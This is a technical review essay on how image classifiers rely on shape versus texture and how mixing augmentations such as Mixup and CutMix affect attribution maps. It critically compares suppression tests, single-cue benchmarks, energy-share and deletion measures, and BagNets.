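Even without false edges, comparing the two losses in accuracy assumes that the tester removed about as much texture as shape. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the bilateral filter left 52% of the original texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. The filter was chosen to preserve shape, which limits how much texture it can remove.

The toy model shows how comparing treatments of unequal strength can mislead. Its shape-disturbed version labels 96.3% of ordinary images correctly and strongly favours texture when the two cues conflict. Shrinking its shape cue to a fifth lowers accuracy to 93.4%, while halving its texture cue raises accuracy to 97.5%, because the two cues then count more equally in the score. Anyone who assumed the two treatments were equally strong would wrongly conclude that this classifier relied only on shape.

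Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the two kinds of damage on one scale. They described each picture by a fixed set of wavelet measurements, which record how much detail of each size it contains in each region. They then found the directions in which the clean pictures of the 16 classes separate best. In this space, with $z_i$ the position of picture $i$, $\mu_k$ the mean of the $n_k$ pictures in class $k$ and $\mu$ the mean of all pictures, separability is

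$$J = \frac{\sum_k n_k\lVert \mu_k-\mu\rVert^2}{\sum_k\sum_{i\in k}\lVert z_i-\mu_k\rVert^2}, \qquad \mathrm{SDI} = 1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

The Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is 0.75 if the ratio of spread between classes to spread within them falls from 4 to 1. Jiang and colleagues weakened texture with Gaussian blur and disrupted shape with smooth warping, each at many strengths, and compared the accuracy retained at similar SDI values.

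All five convolutional networks tested, including ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. This reverses the earlier conclusion and suggests that the networks rely more on texture after all.

Jiang and colleagues also changed both alterations, so matching the damage may not have caused the reversal. In their pilot study, which used a single pair of settings and no matching, four of the five networks already lost more accuracy from blur than from warping. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under warping, whereas the plain ResNet-50 in the earlier study kept 80% under the bilateral filter and 28% after the finer shuffle. Warping improves on shuffling because it avoids false edges, but Gaussian blur damages contours more than a bilateral filter does, so some of the accuracy lost under blur may be due to lost shape. Applying the index to shuffled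 and bilaterally filtered pictures would show how much the matching matters.

The index also measures what a simple classifier loses when it works from wavelet measurements, which may differ from what a person or a deep network loses. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the alterations, networks, dataset and feature space they used. Together, the two papers show that the ranking of shape and texture depends on how one removes them.

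### Showing each cue alone

Kim and colleagues used test pictures that contain either a shape or a texture, so the network never has to choose between the two. They picked ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass and iPod, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry and cheetah. They collected 300 photographs for each class.

For the shape pictures, they separated the object from its background, blurred its interior to remove fine detail, and drew the remaining contours in white on black. For the texture pictures, they cut patches from inside the object, away from its edges, and rearranged them, aiming to avoid a visible grid. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly, so both shape and texture are far clearer than in cue-conflict images.

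The score uses the network's full ranking of classes. If the correct class of picture $i$ comes in position $r_i$, the sensitivity to a cue is the average of $1/r_i$ over the $N$ pictures that show it:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

For three pictures with the correct class in first, second and tenth place, the sensitivity is $(1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53$. Unlike ordinary accuracy, sensitivity gives some credit for a near miss. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

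The BagNet limited to 9-pixel patches scored 0.05 on shape and 0.72 on texture, as expected if the two sets of pictures isolate different cues.

Kim and colleagues then compared 32 ResNet-50s that differed in training. The baseline used only random cropping as augmentation, and the others added a range of methods, from stylised images to adversarial training. The table shows some of the results beside the ordinary shape bias:

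| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias on cue-conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22% |
| Modern recipe (A1), with MixUp and CutMix | 0.83 | 0.67 | 21% |
| Modern recipe (torchvision V2) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 19% |
| AugMix | 0.73 | 0.53 | 32% |
| DeepAugment | 0.71 | 0.52 | 36% |
| Stylised and ordinary photographs | 0.73 | 0.51 | 37% |
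| Both, then ordinary only | 0.68 | 0.54 | 23% |
| SimCLR | 0.59 | 0.43 | 25% |
| Adversarial (a strong attack) | 0.43 | 0.50 | 74% |

The baseline's texture preference was 0.77 on cue-conflict images. On the new test it was 0.49, or 0.50 when calculated from the sensitivities in the paper's appendix, which means the baseline had no real preference there.

All eight networks trained with modern recipes, which mix or mask training images, scored higher than the baseline on both cues. This helps explain Gavrikov and Keuper's odd finding that a modern recipe lowered a network's shape bias while making it more accurate. According to the new test, the network became better at recognising shapes even though its shape bias fell. Adversarial training produced the opposite pattern. The network trained against strong attacks had a shape bias of 74% but was worse than the baseline at recognising both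 shapes and textures.

The table also gives the shape bias of the networks that Geirhos and colleagues trained on both stylised and ordinary photographs, which they had not reported. Training on stylised images alone had raised shape bias to 81%. With ordinary photographs added, it was only 37%, and after fine-tuning on ordinary photographs it was 23%, almost back to the baseline. The fine-tuned network was the most accurate on ImageNet of the networks trained with stylised images, so its gain in accuracy did not require a strong shape bias.

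The benefit of mixing images is less certain than it appears in the table, because the modern recipes also use different optimisers and losses from the baseline and train for 100 to 800 passes. They produce more accurate networks too, and Kim and colleagues found that more accurate networks tended to score higher on both cues. A network trained with CutMix may have an advantage on textures assembled from patches, because they could resemble its training images.

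The word "preference" is also misleading here, because the network never has to choose between shape and texture in a single picture. The ratio compares how well a network recognises ten kinds of shape with how well it recognises ten *other* kinds of texture, so a score of 0.5 partly reflects how hard each set is to recognise. People's accuracy gives a shape preference of only 0.53 on the same ratio, although they chose shape 95.9% of the time when the cues clashed. The individual sensitivities are more informative than the ratio.

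Kim and colleagues validated REFINED-BIAS by checking whether it detects the changes they expected from each training method, such as an increase in shape preference after stylised training. The benchmark matched their expectations for all five groups of methods, while the suppression test from Burgert and colleagues did not, even for training meant to strengthen shape. However, the suppression test measures reliance, which need not change with preference. Some of the expectations are also debatable, such as the assumption that mixing images should favour shape.

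The results also depend on the choice of classes. When Kim and colleagues used classes without a distinctive shape or texture, the expected shifts towards shape were no longer statistically significant. They take this as a reason to use distinctive classes, but it also means the benchmark provides little evidence about how networks tell apart the many ImageNet classes for which both cues matter. They acknowledge that their contour drawings may miss three-dimensional form and that some impression of shape remains in the textures.

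### Neither study compared crops with no crops

The plain networks in both studies were trained on random crops. Burgert and colleagues report in an appendix that their crops kept between 30% and 100% of the picture and that mirror flips were the only other augmentation. The appendix attributes these settings to the modern ResNet-50, apparently by mistake, since that network came pretrained. Kim and colleagues describe their baseline as trained with random cropping only and add the other methods to it, so their comparisons don't test the effect of cropping itself. Jiang and colleagues tested ready-made networks and did not vary the crops either.

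The 30% minimum crop size is also milder than the usual 8%. For the earlier example of a square object filling 36% of the picture, about 61% of these crops would contain the whole object, versus 47% under the standard setting. Hermann and colleagues found that shape bias rises as the minimum crop gets larger, so the plain ResNet-50 in the suppression study may have had a somewhat weaker texture preference than the networks in the original studies. Nobody has measured how its reliance on texture would change with tighter crops.

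Burgert and colleagues also misstate the earlier crop result. In their literature review, they write that Hermann and colleagues showed that blurring and cropping increase shape bias. Blurring did increase it, but random crops lowered it in all four architectures, and restricting the crops raised it. The mistake doesn't affect Burgert and colleagues' own experiments.

Neither paper refutes that finding, because the crop experiments measured preference on the same test images before and after a change in training. Flaws in those images make the absolute level of shape bias hard to interpret. They could also distort the size of the change in preference, for example if style-transfer artefacts affect centre-crop networks less. Running the suppression and single-cue tests on pairs of networks that differ only in their crops would resolve much of this uncertainty.

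### Transformers and networks that learn from text

In the suppression study, a standard vision transformer had almost the same results as the modern ResNet-50. The transformer kept 64% of its accuracy after the finer shuffle and 92% after texture smoothing, compared with 62% and 87% for the ResNet-50. Burgert and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that transformers favour shape by design. Two other transformers, DeiT and Swin, kept more of their accuracy on shuffled pictures (73% and 71%), but they had also been trained with CutMix.

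Jiang and colleagues found a clearer advantage for transformers. At their pilot settings, five transformers kept an average of 84% of their accuracy under both blur and warping, while the convolutional networks kept 68% under blur and 72% under warping. They also used the networks' internal features to predict brain activity recorded from eight people looking at photographs. Blurring or warping the photographs made these predictions worse, but less so for transformers. The two kinds of network also differed in training data and augmentation, so the gap may not come from architecture.

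Transformers' scores on the single-cue test varied with their design. A standard base-size model scored 0.72 on shape and 0.64 on texture. Swin, which gradually connects its small attention windows, scored 0.80 and 0.75. CMT, which combines convolution with attention, scored 0.89 and 0.62. Kim and colleagues suggest that building up from local features to the whole picture helps a network recognise shapes.

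CLIP was the closest overall match to people in the suppression study. It was trained on 400 million captioned images, and Burgert and colleagues suggest that training on captions leads it to rely more on a picture's meaning than on its surface details. The amount and variety of data could also be responsible. Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in several versions of CLIP, but also in DINOv2, which was trained on a large image collection without text.

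*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) separated the two factors better by keeping the photographs the same and adding only a frozen language model. One version adds a loss that makes the similarities between images resemble the similarities between written descriptions of their classes. The other passes the image features through a block taken from the language model. On cue-conflict images made from Tiny ImageNet, both versions gave more shape answers and fewer texture answers than ordinary training did. So language can probably shift preference without extra photographs, though this test shares the weaknesses of other tests that use style-transfer images and does not measure reliance.

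Chatbots that accept pictures are vision-language models, which connect an image encoder to a large language model. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested recent models with downloadable weights from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families. They cite earlier findings that vision-language models are more shape-biased than their own image encoders, and that instructions can shift this bias only within limits. Their own tests did not compare shape with texture.

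Their closest experiment combined the coarse structure of one object (its low spatial frequencies) with the fine detail of another. People named the coarse object 79.5% of the time, and no model did so more than 61.0% of the time. The Gemma models tended to name the fine-detail object, while the InternVL models and most Qwen models tended to name the coarse one. The results show that recent models still differ from people and from one another in which object they name, but the experiment isn't quite a texture test, because sharp outlines also contain fine detail.

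Telling a model which object to name helped only a little. With the best prompt that Gavrikov and colleagues found, the larger Gemma model named the coarse object in 56.5% of pictures, up from 44.1%. Adding 32 trained inputs to the image encoder, with the rest of the model unchanged, worked better. One Qwen model and one InternVL model then named the coarse object in about 99% of pictures. With a different set of inputs, the same models named the *fine-detail* object in 87% and 99% of pictures.

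## Attribution maps of models trained on mixed images

Networks trained on mixed photographs did well when Kim and colleagues showed them shapes and textures separately, though familiarity with pasted patches may have helped. Attribution maps instead score the parts of an ordinary, undamaged photograph. In *Analyzing Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Model Interpretability* (2023, revised 2025), Won, Bae and Kim compared the maps of ResNet-50s trained with and without mixing. Mixing usually made the networks more accurate, but their maps put less weight on the labelled object and did worse on a test of how faithfully they reflect what the network uses.

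### Two ways to combine photographs

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed training on weighted averages. Mixup takes two training photographs, $x_A$ and $x_B$, with labels $y_A$ and $y_B$, and averages both the pixels and the labels:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_A + (1-\lambda)\,x_B, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda)\,y_B$$

Each label is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. The weight $\lambda$ is a new random number between 0 and 1 at each training step.

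Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, kept the formula for the label but replaced the average of the images with a cut and paste:

$$\tilde x = M\odot x_A + (1-M)\odot x_B$$

Here $M$ is a grid of ones and zeros, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The zeros form a rectangle whose sides are $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times those of the image, so it covers a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the image's area. The pixels inside the rectangle come from $x_B$.

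Suppose $x_A$ shows a dog, $x_B$ shows a cat and $\lambda$ is 0.75. One pixel has a brightness of 200 in the dog photograph and 80 in the cat photograph. Mixup gives it a brightness of $0.75\times200 + 0.25\times80 = 170$, and the picture looks like a dog with a faint cat over it. CutMix pastes a patch of the cat photograph onto the dog photograph. The patch is half as wide and half as high as the picture, or 112 by 112 pixels for a standard input. The pixel has a brightness of 80 if it lies inside the patch and 200 if it lies outside. Both methods label the result 75% dog and 25% cat.

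When an image is labelled 75% dog and 25% cat, the network minimizes its cross-entropy loss by predicting those same probabilities. The loss is then 0.56, compared with 1.16 for a prediction of 99% dog and 1% cat. Mixing therefore changes the images and also discourages confident predictions.

The random weight $\lambda$ follows a Beta($\alpha$, $\alpha$) distribution. Yun and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$, which makes every value of $\lambda$ equally likely. Zhang and colleagues found that Mixup worked best on ImageNet with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.4. In that range, $\lambda$ is mostly near 0 or 1, so one photograph dominates. With large $\alpha$, the network underfitted, meaning it did not learn even the training images well.

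*On Mixup Regularization* (2020) connects mixup to the noise penalty in Bishop's analysis. Averaged over all possible partners, a mixed image is the original faded towards the average of the training set. Choosing a particular partner adds noise with a mean of zero. The same is true of the labels, so mixup is ordinary training on altered images and labels with random noise added to both.

Training on mixed images makes it harder for a network to memorise its training set. When Zhang and colleagues replaced 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, an ordinary network ended training with a test error of 16.6%, compared with 6.4% for one trained with strong Mixup.

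On ImageNet, Yun and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.3% to 77.4% with Mixup and to 78.6% with CutMix, after 300 passes through the data. Long training seems to matter, since Zhang and colleagues gained only 0.2 points from Mixup after 90 passes but 1.5 points after 200.

Mixup and CutMix still improve average accuracy when researchers repeat the training. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* reports averages over five runs of 76.9% for ordinary training, 77.8% for Mixup and 78.5% for CutMix. However, Mixup lowered accuracy in 332 of the 1,000 classes and CutMix in 225. The average loss in those classes was about 2 points, or one of ImageNet's 50 validation images per class, so chance may account for a fair number of these losses.

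### How much of the map falls on the object

Won and colleagues made attribution maps with five methods, including Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation traces the class score back to individual pixels, keeping only positive values along the way. Selvaraju and colleagues combined this finer-grained method with Grad-CAM to highlight a tiger cat's stripes.

The energy test compares each map with a rectangular box around the labelled object. If $L_{ij}$ is the map's value at position $(i,j)$, the energy share is

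$$E = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\text{box}} L_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}}$$

If a map's values add up to 10 and those inside the box add up to 6, its energy share is 0.6. Won and colleagues treat this share as a measure of agreement with people, who would presumably point to the object if asked to justify the label.

The table gives the main results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, averaged over the attribution methods. The deletion score measures faithfulness, and higher is better.

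| Measure | Ordinary training | CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 76.3% | 78.6% |
| Energy share, five methods | 0.559 | 0.500 |
| Energy share without guided backpropagation | 0.536 | 0.504 |
| Inter-Model Deletion score | 52.1 | 46.2 |

Even in the ordinary network's maps, 44% of the energy is outside the box. A uniform map would score the fraction of the picture that the box covers. If that is about 36%, the ImageNet average, the ordinary network scores 0.20 above this baseline and the CutMix network 0.14, a considerable drop on this scale.

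However, much of the gap comes from one attribution method, guided backpropagation. Without it, the gap shrinks from 0.059 to 0.032. The averages imply that guided backpropagation alone gave about 0.65 for the ordinary network and 0.48 for the CutMix network, a far larger gap than the other four methods show on average. Those four still put less energy in the box after CutMix, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on guided backpropagation, but its size does. The five-method average is also somewhat arbitrary, since a different choice of methods would have given a different gap.

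### Better boxes from wider maps

The drop in energy share seems at odds with an earlier result. Yun and colleagues located objects with class activation maps, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, by drawing a box around the bright part of each map and comparing it with the true box. CutMix raised a ResNet-50's localisation score from 46.3% to 47.3% on ImageNet and from 49.4% to 54.8% on a set of bird photographs. Mixup lowered it slightly on both, to 45.8% and 49.3%. The usual form of this score counts a box only if the predicted label is also correct, so part of CutMix's gain may come from its better classification accuracy.

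The two results are compatible because localisation penalises a map that is too small and the energy share does not. Suppose an animal covers 100 cells of a grid. A map that highlights 30 cells, all on the animal's head, has an energy share of 1.0. But it covers only 30% of the animal, so it fails the usual localisation requirement that the overlap be at least half of the combined area. Another map highlights 90 cells on the animal and 30 in the background. Its energy share is lower, at 0.75, but it locates the animal correctly because the overlap is 90 of the combined 130 cells, or 69%.

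Yun and colleagues designed CutMix to make networks recognise objects from partial views. If a patch covers a dog's head, for example, the network must recognise the dog by its belly or legs. In their example maps, the CutMix network located both dogs in a picture that combined a Saint Bernard with a poodle, while the Mixup network seemed unable to select regions clearly. They suggest that the ambiguity of blended pictures makes a network rely on the few most distinctive parts. For one of two object detectors, starting from a ResNet-50 trained with Mixup also lowered the score from 75.6 to 73.9, while starting from one trained with CutMix raised it to 76.7.

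Other evidence suggests that the two kinds of mixing should be treated separately. In *FMix*, Harris, Marcu and colleagues (2020) trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 five times with each method and summed the values in its Grad-CAM maps. The average total was 146 for the baseline, 162 for Mixup (11% higher) and 131 for CutMix (10% lower), with a standard deviation of 6 or less in each case.

In a separate experiment, Harris and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, networks that compress pictures and then reconstruct them. They estimated how much information about the original photographs the compressed versions kept. Mixup lowered the estimate from 78 to 70, and CutMix raised it to 83. They argue that this is because a convolutional filter at most positions in a CutMix picture covers only one of the two photographs, so it learns from realistic detail, whereas every position in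 a Mixup picture is a blend.

The total energy doesn't show where the energy lies, so these figures don't contradict the energy shares on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 pictures are also tiny, and the ten classes are easy to tell apart. But anyone who claims that mixing in general spreads attention over a picture would have to explain why the two methods moved the total in opposite directions.

### Deleting patches without flattering sturdy networks

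The energy test measures whether a map looks sensible, not whether it is faithful. If a network recognises cows by the grass around them, a faithful map should highlight the grass, so the share of its energy on the cow will be low.

Deletion tests check whether an attribution map is faithful to the network. The tester blanks out patches of the image in an order based on the map and records how the network's output changes. If the map ranks the patches correctly, blanking out high-ranked patches should change the output much more than blanking out low-ranked ones.

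Scores on the deletion test are hard to compare across networks, because some networks cope better than others with missing patches. When Yun and colleagues blacked out either the centre or the edges of ImageNet pictures, training with CutMix greatly reduced the resulting errors, even though its training pictures contain no black areas. Mixup helped only a little. Won and colleagues found that networks that cope well with covered pictures tend to score higher on the plain deletion test. The score therefore depends on the network's robustness as well as the quality of the map.

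Their solution, Inter-Model Deletion, repeats the test with patches in random order and subtracts the result:

$$\text{Inter-Model Deletion} = D_{\text{map}} - D_{\text{random}}$$

A random order contains no information about the network, so $D_{\text{random}}$ reflects only how the network responds to missing patches in general. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 68.14 with its attribution maps and 16.00 with random patches, a difference of 52.1. The difference for the CutMix model was 46.2.

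The paper gives the ordinary network's average plain deletion score on ImageNet as 63.14, but the five entries behind that figure average 68.14, which also matches the sum of the random score and the corrected score. Using 68.14 nearly removes Mixup's clear lead over ordinary training on the plain test, so Mixup is a much weaker example of a sturdy network with an inflated score than the printed average suggests.

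Subtraction is a sensible but rough correction, because it assumes that sturdiness adds the same amount to both scores. This assumption can fail, as in a made-up example where a simplified test deletes a picture's ten patches one at a time, least important first, and counts how often the network is still right. Network A recognises a dog only by its head, while network B can use either the head or the legs. Both have perfectly faithful maps, so the patches they need are deleted last, and each network is still right after nine of the ten deletions, for a score of 90.

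When patches are deleted in random order, network A classifies correctly after 45% of deletions on average, because its one essential patch may be deleted at any point. Network B classifies correctly after 63%, because it fails only once both of its patches are deleted. The corrected scores are 45 for A and 27 for B. The network that uses more kinds of evidence gets the lower score, although its map is just as faithful.

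CutMix trains networks to classify images without the part the patch covers, so it may well produce networks like B. The fall from 52.1 to 46.2 is some evidence of less faithful maps, but redundant cues in the images could account for part of it. Comparing networks that cope equally well with random deletions would help separate the two explanations.

### RecursiveMix and the transformers

RecursiveMix was an exception to the general decline in map quality. It shrinks the images from the previous training step, pastes them into the current ones, and splits the label by area as CutMix does. It also adds a loss that rewards consistent predictions about the same content in both steps. That loss may be why its maps did not get worse, although the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The result does show that splitting labels by area doesn't necessarily make maps worse.

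Won and colleagues also tested vision transformers, where the mixing method HTM lowered the deletion score, but almost all of the drop came from Grad-CAM. This result calls for caution because Grad-CAM relies on each position in the last layer corresponding to a place in the picture, and self-attention may weaken that correspondence. If scores from the other attribution methods barely change, it is more likely that Grad-CAM became less suitable for the network than that the network started to use different evidence.

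Other ways of training also change attribution maps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that ordinary networks produce noisy, diffuse maps, and that adversarial training makes them sparser, concentrating the score in fewer pixels. The sparser maps changed less when the researchers added noise to the image, but could be less stable in other respects. Smoothing the network's feature maps during training restored much of the lost stability and kept the attribution maps sparse. Sparser maps do not guarantee that a network has learned better features, since adversarially trained networks recognised both isolated shapes and isolated textures less well than the baseline in tests by Kim and colleagues.

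### Mixing images against mixing labels

Mixup and CutMix change both the image and its label. Won and colleagues separated the effects of these changes and found that mixing labels harmed interpretability more than mixing images did.

The rule for splitting labels may explain this. In the earlier example, a quarter-size patch from a cat photograph covers part of a dog photograph. If each animal is centred and fills 36% of its picture, a patch placed in the centre shows 69% of the cat and hides 69% of the dog. The mixed picture contains more than twice as much cat as dog, but its label is still 75% dog. The network can match that label only by giving heavy weight to the dog's edges or their surroundings. Over many such pictures, it may learn to treat a lawn or a dog basket as evidence for "dog".

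This account is speculative, but it predicts the pattern in the maps, since a network that has learned to use the surroundings should have more energy outside the box. It applies less well to Mixup, which blends two whole photographs in the same proportions as their labels. If it is right, label mixing should do less damage under Mixup than under CutMix.

Going back to unmixed labels would lose much of CutMix's gain in accuracy. Yun and colleagues tested a version on CIFAR-100 that gives each mixed image a single label, taken from whichever photograph covers more of it. Its error was 15.9%, compared with 16.5% without CutMix and 14.5% with labels split in proportion to area, so single labels kept less than a third of the improvement. Always splitting the label in half, regardless of area, gave an error of 15.2%.

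Zhang and colleagues found the same for Mixup on CIFAR-10. They tried each version with a weak and a strong penalty on large weights. The better of the two error rates was 5.18% without mixing, 5.17% with mixed images and single labels, and 4.24% with both mixed. Mixing the images alone barely changed the error, so at least on these small images, the gain in accuracy depends on mixing the labels, which also does the most harm to the maps.

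Uncertain labels in general may not be the problem. Label smoothing takes a little probability away from the correct class and spreads it over all the others, whatever the picture contains. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) tested it on handwritten digits surrounded by fragments of other digits. In sample maps from three training runs, smoothing made the networks ignore the clutter for every digit except 1. The task is much simpler than ImageNet, but the result suggests that a softened label can narrow a map as well as widen it. CutMix differs from label smoothing in that its label depends on the area of the patch, though not on what the patch shows.

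Some newer methods choose the mixed regions more carefully. *Informed Mixing* (2025) describes GradMix, which uses attribution maps during training to decide how to mix. In the paper's sample maps for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, networks trained with GradMix had larger active areas and followed the objects better. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the maps covered goldfish more precisely, and in one case the network trained without GradMix had learned almost nothing but the background. These examples were picked for display and come without an energy share or a deletion score, so they are weaker evidence than the measurements by Won and colleagues. They do suggest that a map can widen without spilling into the background. *$S^{2}$-FracMix* (2026) mixes images in a way that preserves the label. If label mixing is the main cause of the damage, methods of this kind should avoid most of that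 damage, and the tests by Won and colleagues could check whether they do.

### Why a wider map is hard to interpret

A map that extends beyond the object's box could mean that the network has learned to use more kinds of evidence. Li and colleagues' theory gives this reading some support, since it treats CutMix as sometimes removing features, as cropping does, as well as mixing in features from another image. Better localisation and greater tolerance of occlusion also support it. This reading explains why a map would cover more of the object, but it explains energy outside the box only if the extra evidence lies there or the map is coarse enough to spill over the edge.

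The network might instead be using the background. The fall in energy share is consistent with this, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy depends on the background. To measure that directly, one could replace the backgrounds of test photographs and compare how much accuracy ordinary and CutMix networks lose.

Alternatively, the network may use much the same evidence as before, and the map may show it less accurately. The lower deletion score supports this explanation, although redundant evidence can also lower the score. The disagreement between attribution methods fits it too, since a real change in what the network uses should appear in most of the maps, not mainly in those from guided backpropagation or Grad-CAM.

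The digit experiment suggests that a diffuse map can be entirely faithful even if it would score poorly on the energy test. For the digit 1, the maps covered the entire picture, including areas without any writing, and label smoothing made this more pronounced. A stray straight line in the clutter looks just like a 1, so the position of a line doesn't help identify the digit. The researchers suggest that the network checks that there are no curves anywhere, which requires using the whole picture.

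None of these readings shows whether the network uses texture. A dog's body has both texture, in its fur, and shape, in its legs, ears and outline, so a map that spreads from the head to the whole body could reflect more reliance on either cue. Attribution to the background is also ambiguous, because grass is mostly texture but a fence or a dog basket has a distinct shape. Won and colleagues measured where the maps put their energy and how well they ranked patches, but identifying which cue the network uses inside a bright region requires altering that cue.

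## Using attribution maps to tell texture from shape

Dorneles and colleagues tried to measure how augmentation changes the image regions a network uses, without relying on people to inspect attribution maps. They trained an EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 without augmentation and compared its Grad-CAM maps with those of networks trained with each of seven augmentations. All seven augmentations raised accuracy and changed the maps, but the researchers' measures barely distinguished one augmentation from another.

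Even a clear difference would not have shown whether texture or shape caused it. Some other methods come closer to separating the two, especially when researchers also alter the images and measure how accuracy changes.

### Seven augmentations against one baseline

The baseline network trained on 45,000 photographs. For each augmentation, Dorneles and colleagues added one altered copy of every photograph and trained three networks with different random seeds. They tested random crops, affine transformations (rotating, shifting, scaling and shearing), elastic distortion, colour jitter, histogram equalisation, Gaussian blur, and a version of CutMix that keeps a single label. All 22 networks started from the same weights and trained for 30 passes through their data.

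For each of the 10,000 test images, they made a map for the class that each network predicted and compared it with the baseline's map. One measure was the mean absolute difference between two maps $P$ and $Q$ with $N$ pixels, each scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{MAD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\lvert P_j - Q_j\rvert$$

They also used the squared difference, two kinds of correlation, and an overlap rate. The overlap rate takes the brightest 20%, 10% or 5% of pixels in each map and divides the area that is bright in both by the area that is bright in either. A final measure compared the predicted probabilities instead of the maps.

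For every augmentation, the median correlation with the baseline's map was below 0.5. Quite a few maps correlated negatively, so they were bright where the baseline's map was dark. The overlap rate fell as the threshold narrowed from 20% to 5%. Dorneles and colleagues concluded that the augmented networks and the baseline assign high importance to different regions.

Much of that fall probably comes from comparing smaller regions. Two unrelated maps would overlap by about 11% by chance at the 20% threshold, but by only 2.6% at the 5% threshold. A small shift also reduces the overlap more when the regions are small. If a bright 4-by-4 block of cells moves one cell sideways, the overlap is still 60%, but for a 2-by-2 block it is 33%. The last feature maps of an EfficientNet-B0 have only 7 by 7 cells for a 224-pixel input, so the brightest 5% is just two or three cells.

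The distributions of these measures looked similar for all seven augmentations, so Dorneles and colleagues checked whether pairs of augmentations changed the maps of the same images. For the mean absolute difference, the correlations between pairs ranged only from 0.58 to 0.67. The ranking of the pairs hinted at groups, with CutMix, affine transformations and colour jitter in one and blur and elastic distortion in another. Blur and CutMix were among the four least similar pairs on all eight measures.

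These groups don't match the division between geometric and appearance-changing augmentation. Colour jitter is grouped with affine transformations, and blur with elastic distortion. The groups also don't show the contrast that Hermann and colleagues found between random crops, which favour texture, and colour distortion and blur, which favour shape. They are also weaker evidence than eight measures would suggest, because three are overlap rates that differ only in their threshold.

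### What the comparison cannot separate

Two networks trained the same way with different seeds will also produce somewhat different maps. A single baseline is not enough to tell how much of the difference between augmented and unaugmented networks comes from the seed. Dorneles and colleagues could have estimated this from their three networks per augmentation, because the maps of two crop-trained networks differ only by chance, but they averaged over the three instead.

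Sharing one baseline also makes the augmentations look more alike than they are. Take a single number from each map, such as the brightness of one region, and suppose that every network's value is a common value plus independent noise of variance 1. If $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the noise in two augmented networks and $e_0$ is the noise in the baseline, then

$$\mathrm{Corr}(e_A - e_0,\; e_B - e_0) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(e_0)}{\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{2}} = 0.5$$

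The two differences correlate at 0.5 although the augmentations have nothing in common. Distances between whole maps are more complicated, but some of the reported similarity between augmentations may well come from quirks of the single baseline.

Training length is another problem. The augmented sets were twice as large, so 30 passes took about 84,000 training steps, compared with 42,000 for the baseline. Dorneles and colleagues kept whichever version of each network did best on a validation set, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Training the baseline on two unaltered copies of every photograph would have been a better control.

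The study by Dorneles and colleagues improves on its predecessor. They report that Tang, Sharma and Zhang (2020) compared the maps of networks trained with five augmentations on MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits, using only one network per augmentation. Handwritten digits have almost no surface texture, so that study could hardly have detected a shift towards it. CIFAR-10 is better suited to detecting such a shift, but its pictures are still too small to show much fur.

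### Why location does not identify the cue

Even with many baselines, the main difficulty would remain: Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by a weight and adds up the results, and the sum doesn't show which feature map contributed. Suppose that one feature map responds to fur and another to the curve of an animal's back, and both have the value 1 in the same cell. If one network gives fur a weight of 0.9 and the curve 0.1, and another network reverses the weights, both Grad-CAM maps have a brightness of 1.0 in that cell, even though the first network relies mostly on texture and the second mostly on shape.

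In *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models*, Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2024) studied networks that detect solar panels in aerial photographs. In one false alarm, Grad-CAM highlighted a shadehouse with the colour and overall shape of a panel. The map showed where the mistake was, but not whether the colour, the shape or something else had caused it.

### Networks that classify from small patches

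One way around the problem is to use BagNets, which Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, designed to be easier to explain. A BagNet computes a list of features $h_p$ for each small patch $p$, averages the lists over all $P$ patches, and multiplies the average by a list of class weights $w_c$. Since the last step is linear, the class score is also an average of separate patch scores:

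$$y^c = w_c\cdot\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} h_p = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} w_c\cdot h_p$$

If three patches score 6, 3 and 0 for "cat", the class score is their average, 3, and the patches contribute two-thirds, one-third and none of it. A heat map of these patch scores is therefore an exact breakdown of the class score, whereas Grad-CAM gives an estimate.

A BagNet using patches of only 17 by 17 pixels matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. Brendel and Bethge also found that BagNets resemble VGG-16, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 in the errors they make and the parts of a picture they are sensitive to. They suggest that deep networks improved on older methods mostly through better fine-tuning rather than a different strategy. The patch-shuffling results of Burgert and colleagues count against this explanation for an ordinary ResNet-50.

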